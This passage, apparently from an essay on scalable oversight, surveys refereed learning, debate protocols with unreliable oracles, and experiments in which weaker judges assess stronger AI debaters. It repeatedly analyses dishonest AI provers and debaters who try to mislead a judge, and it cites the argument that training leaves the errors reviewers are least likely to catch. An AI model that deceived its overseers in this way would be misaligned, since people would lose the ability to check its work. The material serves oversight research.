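Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. Suppose a company wants to show a partner that its secret molecule passes a set of laboratory tests, without revealing the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this for every oracle, even if the partner works for as long as the original computation took. Their proof compares two worlds, as the lower bound for debate does. The partner can tell a molecule that passes from one that fails only by testing it, and to do that she has to know what it is. A second prover doesn't help, because the company would have to hide the molecule from this opponent too. Signed test results avoid the problem, because the partner no longer has to run a test herself.

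### Checking a model on samples

All these protocols check a computation that the judge could have written down. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when she has no description of the task, as with the network that predicts melting points. She can still ask how often the network is right across some population of alloys, but she will never test them all, so she has to rely on samples.

To estimate the network's error rate to within $\eta$ on her own, the judge needs to test on the order of $1/\eta^2$ alloys. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff asked in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021) when checking a claim about learning takes less data than the learning itself. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, describe how one of their techniques would apply here. The judge sends the prover about $1/\eta^2$ alloys, and the prover reports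 how each one behaves. She also has about $1/\eta$ alloys that she has tested herself, and she hides those results from the prover so that she can catch false reports.

For $\eta=0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the prover tests 10,000 alloys and the judge tests 100. This is the same saving as in the spot checks on Alice's list, and for the same reason. To move the estimate by 1%, the prover has to lie about 1% of the alloys, and with about 100 hidden results the judge will probably find one of those lies.

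Canetti and colleagues think 100 experiments can still be too many. Their example is two AI models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, a researcher may have to make and purify the proteins and then image them with an electron microscope at very low temperature. Lower bounds by Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a single prover can't reduce the number much further, so Canetti and colleagues add a second prover.

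### Choosing the better of two models

In refereed learning, the judge has to choose between two models, $h_0$ and $h_1$, with the help of two provers, at least one of whom is honest. Let $f(x)$ be the truth about input $x$, let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of inputs she cares about, and let

$$L(h)=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[h(x)\ne f(x)]$$

be a model's error rate. A protocol is an $(\alpha,\eta,\beta)$-refereed learning protocol if, whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does, the model $h_\rho$ that she picks satisfies

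$$\Pr\big[L(h_\rho)\le\alpha\min\{L(h_0),L(h_1)\}+\eta\big]\ge1-\beta.$$

If the judge can tolerate an additive error $\eta$, she draws about $1/\eta^2$ inputs at random and asks both provers for the truth and for both models' predictions on each. If the provers' reports match, she uses them. If they differ, she checks one disputed value herself and accepts the rest of the reports from the prover who was right about it. She therefore runs at most one experiment herself, instead of about 100.

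The provers still have to run about 10,000 tests. Also allowing a multiplicative error of $1+\varepsilon$ reduces this number. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the provers run the two models on about 10,000 alloys but need the true answer for only about 100. If the better model is wrong on 5% of alloys, the model the judge picks is wrong on at most 6.5%.

By the main theorem, the judge can achieve $\alpha=1+\varepsilon$ with no additive error ($\eta=0$) using a single query to the truth, for every $\varepsilon,\beta>0$ and every distribution on $d$-bit inputs. Her running time is polynomial in $d$ and grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. If errors vary in size, such as errors measured in degrees, the factor is $3+\varepsilon$ instead of $1+\varepsilon$. Canetti and colleagues say that with a single prover, comparable accuracy would require checking the truth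 at almost every possible input.

The protocol ignores inputs where the two models agree, because these add equally to both error rates. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely recipes and each model predicts only whether the alloy melts. The models disagree about three million recipes, and $h_0$ is wrong on one million of these and $h_1$ on the other two million. In more than 99% of random samples of 51 recipes from the three million, $h_1$ makes most of the errors.

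To choose one of these recipes at random, the judge puts the three million in order and picks a random position, and the provers tell her which recipe is there. If they disagree, she narrows the dispute by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate. Forty halvings are enough to get from a trillion recipes to a single one, and she then runs both models on that recipe.

In this example she could have found the disagreements herself by running both models on about 17 million random recipes, which might take little compute, and then melting 51 alloys. When disagreements are so rare that no feasible sample contains one, she can't do this, and the provers may be unable to find them either. Canetti and colleagues prove that provers who can only run the models may need a number of runs exponential in $d$. Even if everyone can read the models' code, a general protocol with no additive error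 could solve problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time. The provers can be efficient when they know something useful about the models, such as that each depends on only a few known bits of the input.

With a single experiment, the judge also depends heavily on having an honest prover, meaning one that follows the protocol and reports correct values. As in debate, a well-meaning prover loses if the judge happens to check one of its mistakes. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the guarantees often still hold when both provers only want to win, and they point to a related protocol for checking computations that is already in commercial use among competing, self-interested parties. The disputes there are about calculations, which a competent party can get exactly right.

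Finally, the judge must be able to choose which experiment to run and to look up how likely each input is. Canetti and colleagues prove that if she learns the truth only from randomly drawn examples, or knows the distribution only through its samples, she needs at least on the order of $1/\eta$ examples, even with two provers. Suppose $h_0$ is always right and $h_1$ is wrong about one alloy in a million. A dishonest prover can claim that $h_1$ is always right, and nothing the judge sees will contradict this until that alloy turns up. She needs only one experiment if she can order a test of that alloy, but if she has to rely on whatever the laboratory happens to melt, she should expect to wait for about a million melts.

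## When access to the facts is limited, slow or unreliable

These protocols assume an ideal laboratory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' oracle answers any party at once, as often as asked and without side effects. It can't favour one debater, because its answers define what counts as true. Real experiments can fall short on each of these points.

### What real experiments are like

In the 1990s, American researchers recruited 16,608 women for a trial of hormone therapy and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. They stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the treatment was doing more harm than good. Debate can reduce the number of trials a judge has to run, but each trial still takes just as long. If a training debate depended on the result of a trial like this one, the debater would have to wait about five years to find out whether it had won.

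Some events happen only once. In February 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded about two dozen neutrinos from an exploding star. A judge can't settle an objection by repeating the test, so she has to rely on the three sets of records and on what physicists know about the detectors.

Other tests are too dangerous to run, such as infecting people with smallpox to find out whether a drug cures it. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, it relied on tests in animals infected with related viruses and on safety tests in healthy people. A judge in this position gets an answer to a different question, so the debaters have to argue about how well results in monkeys and rabbits predict results in humans.

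Access can also be unequal. Only the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, currently produces Higgs bosons. Two teams with separate detectors can check each other's results there, but a sceptic outside those teams can't repeat the collisions elsewhere.

Finally, an instrument can be wrong in the same direction every time. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from Geneva had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. They repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same result. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which had shifted all the readings.

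### Repeating a biased measurement

Repetition reduces random errors but leaves a constant error as it was. Suppose a thermometer reads $b$ degrees too high and its readings also scatter at random with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of $n$ readings is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

With $b=50$ and $\sigma=20$, the typical error is about 54 degrees for a single reading and about 50 degrees for the average of 100 readings.

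Repeating a test can make the judge's position worse on a yes/no question. Suppose an alloy melts at 1,470 °C and the judge asks whether it melts below 1,500 °C. This thermometer's readings average 1,520 °C, so a single test gives the wrong answer about 84% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 tests is almost always wrong, and the judge will be very confident in it.

The noisy protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues tolerates random answers as long as the program reaches the right conclusion noticeably more often than not. They leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some queries. They suggest two versions of this problem, one where the errors can fall on any set of queries of limited size and one where they fall on a set chosen at random.

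The Lipschitz condition doesn't solve this, because its bound on the damage depends on the largest error on any single query. If an alloy always melts but the furnace test always shows it staying solid, that error is 100 percentage points. Even for a program with $K=1$, the bound then allows the probability of a "yes" to change by almost 100 points.

Robust computations tolerate errors in the facts better. In the earlier example of a majority of 1,000 alloys, Alice needed more than 100 false readings to change the answer, and 44 random checks would catch her with 99% confidence. If the furnace gives wrong results for 40 alloys, and all 40 errors help Alice, she needs only a little over 60 lies, and the judge needs about 75 checks for the same confidence. If the furnace gave wrong results in Alice's favour for more than 100 alloys, she could win without lying.

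Published records can be biased in this way. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large on average. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original was wrong, but purely random errors would have left the average effect unchanged, and journals have long preferred to publish positive findings. So a debater who argues that an effect exists can quote more of the literature than an opponent who correctly denies it.

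A judge may also count the same error several times. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may produce more closely related errors than human researchers do. The forum version of the paper adds that debate and similar protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If any two of $n$ readings have errors with correlation $r$, together they are worth only

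$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, thirty laboratories are worth about four, and no number of laboratories is worth more than five.

### Letting the opponent overrule the oracle

UK AISI's alignment team proposed a way to protect debate from biased answers in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The post is about errors of human judgement, but the method would work the same way for a furnace. It assumes that the oracle $H$ is usually right, and that nobody knows where it is wrong:

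$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[H(x)\text{ is wrong}]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution over questions.

In the protocol, Bob chooses a rule that rejects questions making up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, he can replace the oracle's answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$.

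Suppose Alice claims that more than 600 of 1,000 alloys melt. Each alloy is equally likely under $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, so Bob can overrule 50 results. If 612 alloys melt, he can change 50 of them to "solid", which leaves 562, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. She is safe only if at least 651 melt. The protocol protects the judge from a biased furnace by rejecting true claims that have too small a margin.

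This makes it hard to prove anything about a single object. Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question. If the question is whether one new alloy melts below 1,500 °C, he can reject every test of that alloy, which may be a tiny fraction of all possible tests. A reader of the post raised the same objection using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Alice would need an argument that didn't depend on the rejected answers.

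The choice of $\mu$ also matters, because people might be right about 99% of the questions they normally receive while trained debaters learn to ask mostly about the other 1%. AISI's post points out that developers can always see which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the distribution of questions people normally receive. Whichever distribution they use, they still have to assume that errors are rare. They have reason to doubt this if, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues, optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

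Bob can't write out his rule, since it has to cover every possible question. AISI's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. The judge asks Cliff whether to reject each question and resets him every time, so that he can't adapt his answers. She also asks him about random questions from $\mu$, to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers to distrust anywhere in the debate. This could be very hard, and the team doesn't know how to let him do it gradually.

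Another reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without the correct answers to compare with. One reply suggested comparing ordinary answers with those from larger, more expert teams working for longer. Another suggestion was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, which sets the margin by how much lost progress developers can tolerate instead of by how often people are wrong. A furnace thermometer is easier to test than a person. Pure gold melts at 1,064 °C, so if the thermometer reads 1,114 °C as gold melts, the judge knows that it reads 50 degrees high at that temperature. She still doesn't know whether the error is the same for an unfamiliar alloy at a higher temperature.

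### Judges who could not see the text

Most experiments with under-informed judges have hidden a document from them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories about 27,700 characters long. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, the judges had almost nothing to go on at first, and in 91% of debates they started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

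The team ran 413 sessions.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or roughly 1,000 characters, yet the judges came within 8.5 percentage points of the estimated ceiling. The difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the two groups were not perfectly matched because the team added consultancy partway through the project.

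These results are good evidence that debate can make up for missing facts when the judge can trust the quotations. They provide less evidence about whether it can make up for missing ability, since judges and debaters came from the same group of people. Reasoning still mattered. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

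Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied both kinds of judge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine sets of 128 questions, with AI models in every role. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In another five, everyone saw the same text, and most of the judges were weaker models than the debaters. The last set added images, which everyone could see.

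Debate helped judges who lacked the article, except for the weakest model, Gemma7B. But all the judges did best when given the article. Results were mixed when the judge lacked ability. Compared with answering alone, debate improved GPT-3.5's accuracy (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1) and reduced the accuracy of Gemma7B. It also reduced the accuracy of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

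The judge's mistakes also differed between logic puzzles and general knowledge. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their best judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error that more facts would not have prevented, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In one of 12 failed debates on general knowledge, by contrast, the judge needed reliable outside information to settle the question.

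This comparison is evidence against treating the two deficits as one, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the tasks also differed in subject and difficulty. One set of hard science questions appeared in both forms, but the hidden text in one form was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which also made the debaters' task much easier.

Hidden-text experiments may also be a poor test of argument. Kenton and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, verified quotations alone seemed to help judges more than quotations and arguments together. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding relevant passages in the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats Kenton and colleagues' recommendation that future experiments give debaters several kinds of advantage over the judge, not only hidden information.

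In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) withheld no information from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. Adding the critic raised the scores of three pairs by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no measurable improvement.

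In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. So debate can also help a judge who lacks ability, although five pairs are too few to support a general rule. A judge who can't see the story needs someone to find the right passage, whereas a judge who can already see the whole problem needs a reason it can check for thinking the solution is wrong.

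Judges also rarely start out knowing nothing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles. They had lived through the pandemic, so hiding the articles could not remove everything they knew. The experiment recorded their opinions before and after the AI systems' arguments, so the change can be measured. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. They found that human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that will shrink as models learn more.

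### Judges with a few questions to ask

A small experiment in 2026 gave judges limited access to the facts. An experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and wrote 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The questions were meant to require combining several facts and some judgement. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its neighbour's.

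Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each argued for one of the two answers. Both could read the full description. Each spoke three times per debate, and the experimenter ran three debates on every question, for a total of 318. The judge was either another copy of the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It read only the debate, but could then ask a fixed number of questions about statements the debaters had made. Another copy of the 70B model answered each question by checking whether the description supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't address it.

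The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 debates) |
| 8B model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse when they were allowed a few checks. For the larger judge, one question raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28, too large a difference to be chance. The evidence for the smaller judge is weaker, and its increase with one question could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 questions proves little, because a judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would have about a 47% chance of judging 39 debates in a row correctly.

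The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered that the text didn't address the point. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and wrongly taken its truth as support for the dishonest answer.

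These failures don't contradict the theorems about debate with an oracle. In those protocols, an honest opponent names the false step and the rules determine what follows from the test, whereas here the judge chose what to check and interpreted the answer itself. The experiment also left little room for improvement, since the larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks. The experimenter suspected that the debaters might be too weak to argue convincingly for a subtly wrong answer. A few checks might have helped more against stronger dishonest debaters. Still, the results show that an extra observation can make a judge less accurate if the judge misreads the answer or checks the wrong thing.

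### Judges with search engines and source documents

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built an AI judge that could search the web and run code. In one test, it had to choose between two long factual answers, one of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time on its own and 81% of the time with the tools.

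A longer prompt, which also told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, raised its accuracy to 78% without any tools. Adding the tools raised it only to 80%. So most of the information that seemed to be missing was already in the model, and the longer prompt helped it use that information. This supports the reduction view for widely known facts, which probably appeared in the model's training data, but it wouldn't apply to a melting point that nobody had measured. Across all their tests, including code and mathematics, Findeis and colleagues found that tools helped in many cases but not all. The judge also had to decide whether to trust what it found online.

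Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same AI judges different amounts of information. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

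On a set of such fact-checking tasks, three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it (guessing would score 50%). The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so access to the source improved accuracy far more than spending more on the judge did. In other tests, the most relevant 11% of the source was almost as useful as all of it, while a plausible document on the wrong subject raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

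Kumar and colleagues also let AI systems revise their work using the judge's feedback. On a test of following instructions, the first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge who hadn't seen the instructions, the revised drafts met only 70%. Systems that were only told to revise reached 87%, and those that got an accurate list of their failures reached 90%. Feedback from a judge who saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the score nearly as much as feedback from a judge who saw neither.

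The authors, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running the tests, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. That is evidence against the theory of regulation from which they derived many of the predictions, but not against the measured effect of the source. A test with three judges can't show what unlimited reasoning would achieve, but the results fit the position that some facts have to be observed. The results also show a problem that the oracle models leave out, which is that an AI system in training would learn from an uninformed judge's mistakes.

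### Looking something up and finding it out

None of the judges in these trials could order a new experiment. When a judge lacks a story or a source document, the missing text already exists and someone can hand it over. In the trials of Kenton and colleagues, software checked each quotation by searching the article for an exact match. This takes a fraction of a second, gives the same result every time and can't favour either side. Running code is a little closer to an experiment, because the output may be unknown beforehand, but most programs are easy to run again.

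Experiments are slower and less certain, but a lookup can't always replace them. Before the hormone trial ended in 2002, a judge with a good library would have found many studies suggesting that the treatment protected women from heart disease. Those studies mostly compared women who chose to take hormones with women who didn't, and the first group tended to be healthier already. The trial assigned the treatment at random, and the women who received it had more heart attacks than those who received a placebo.
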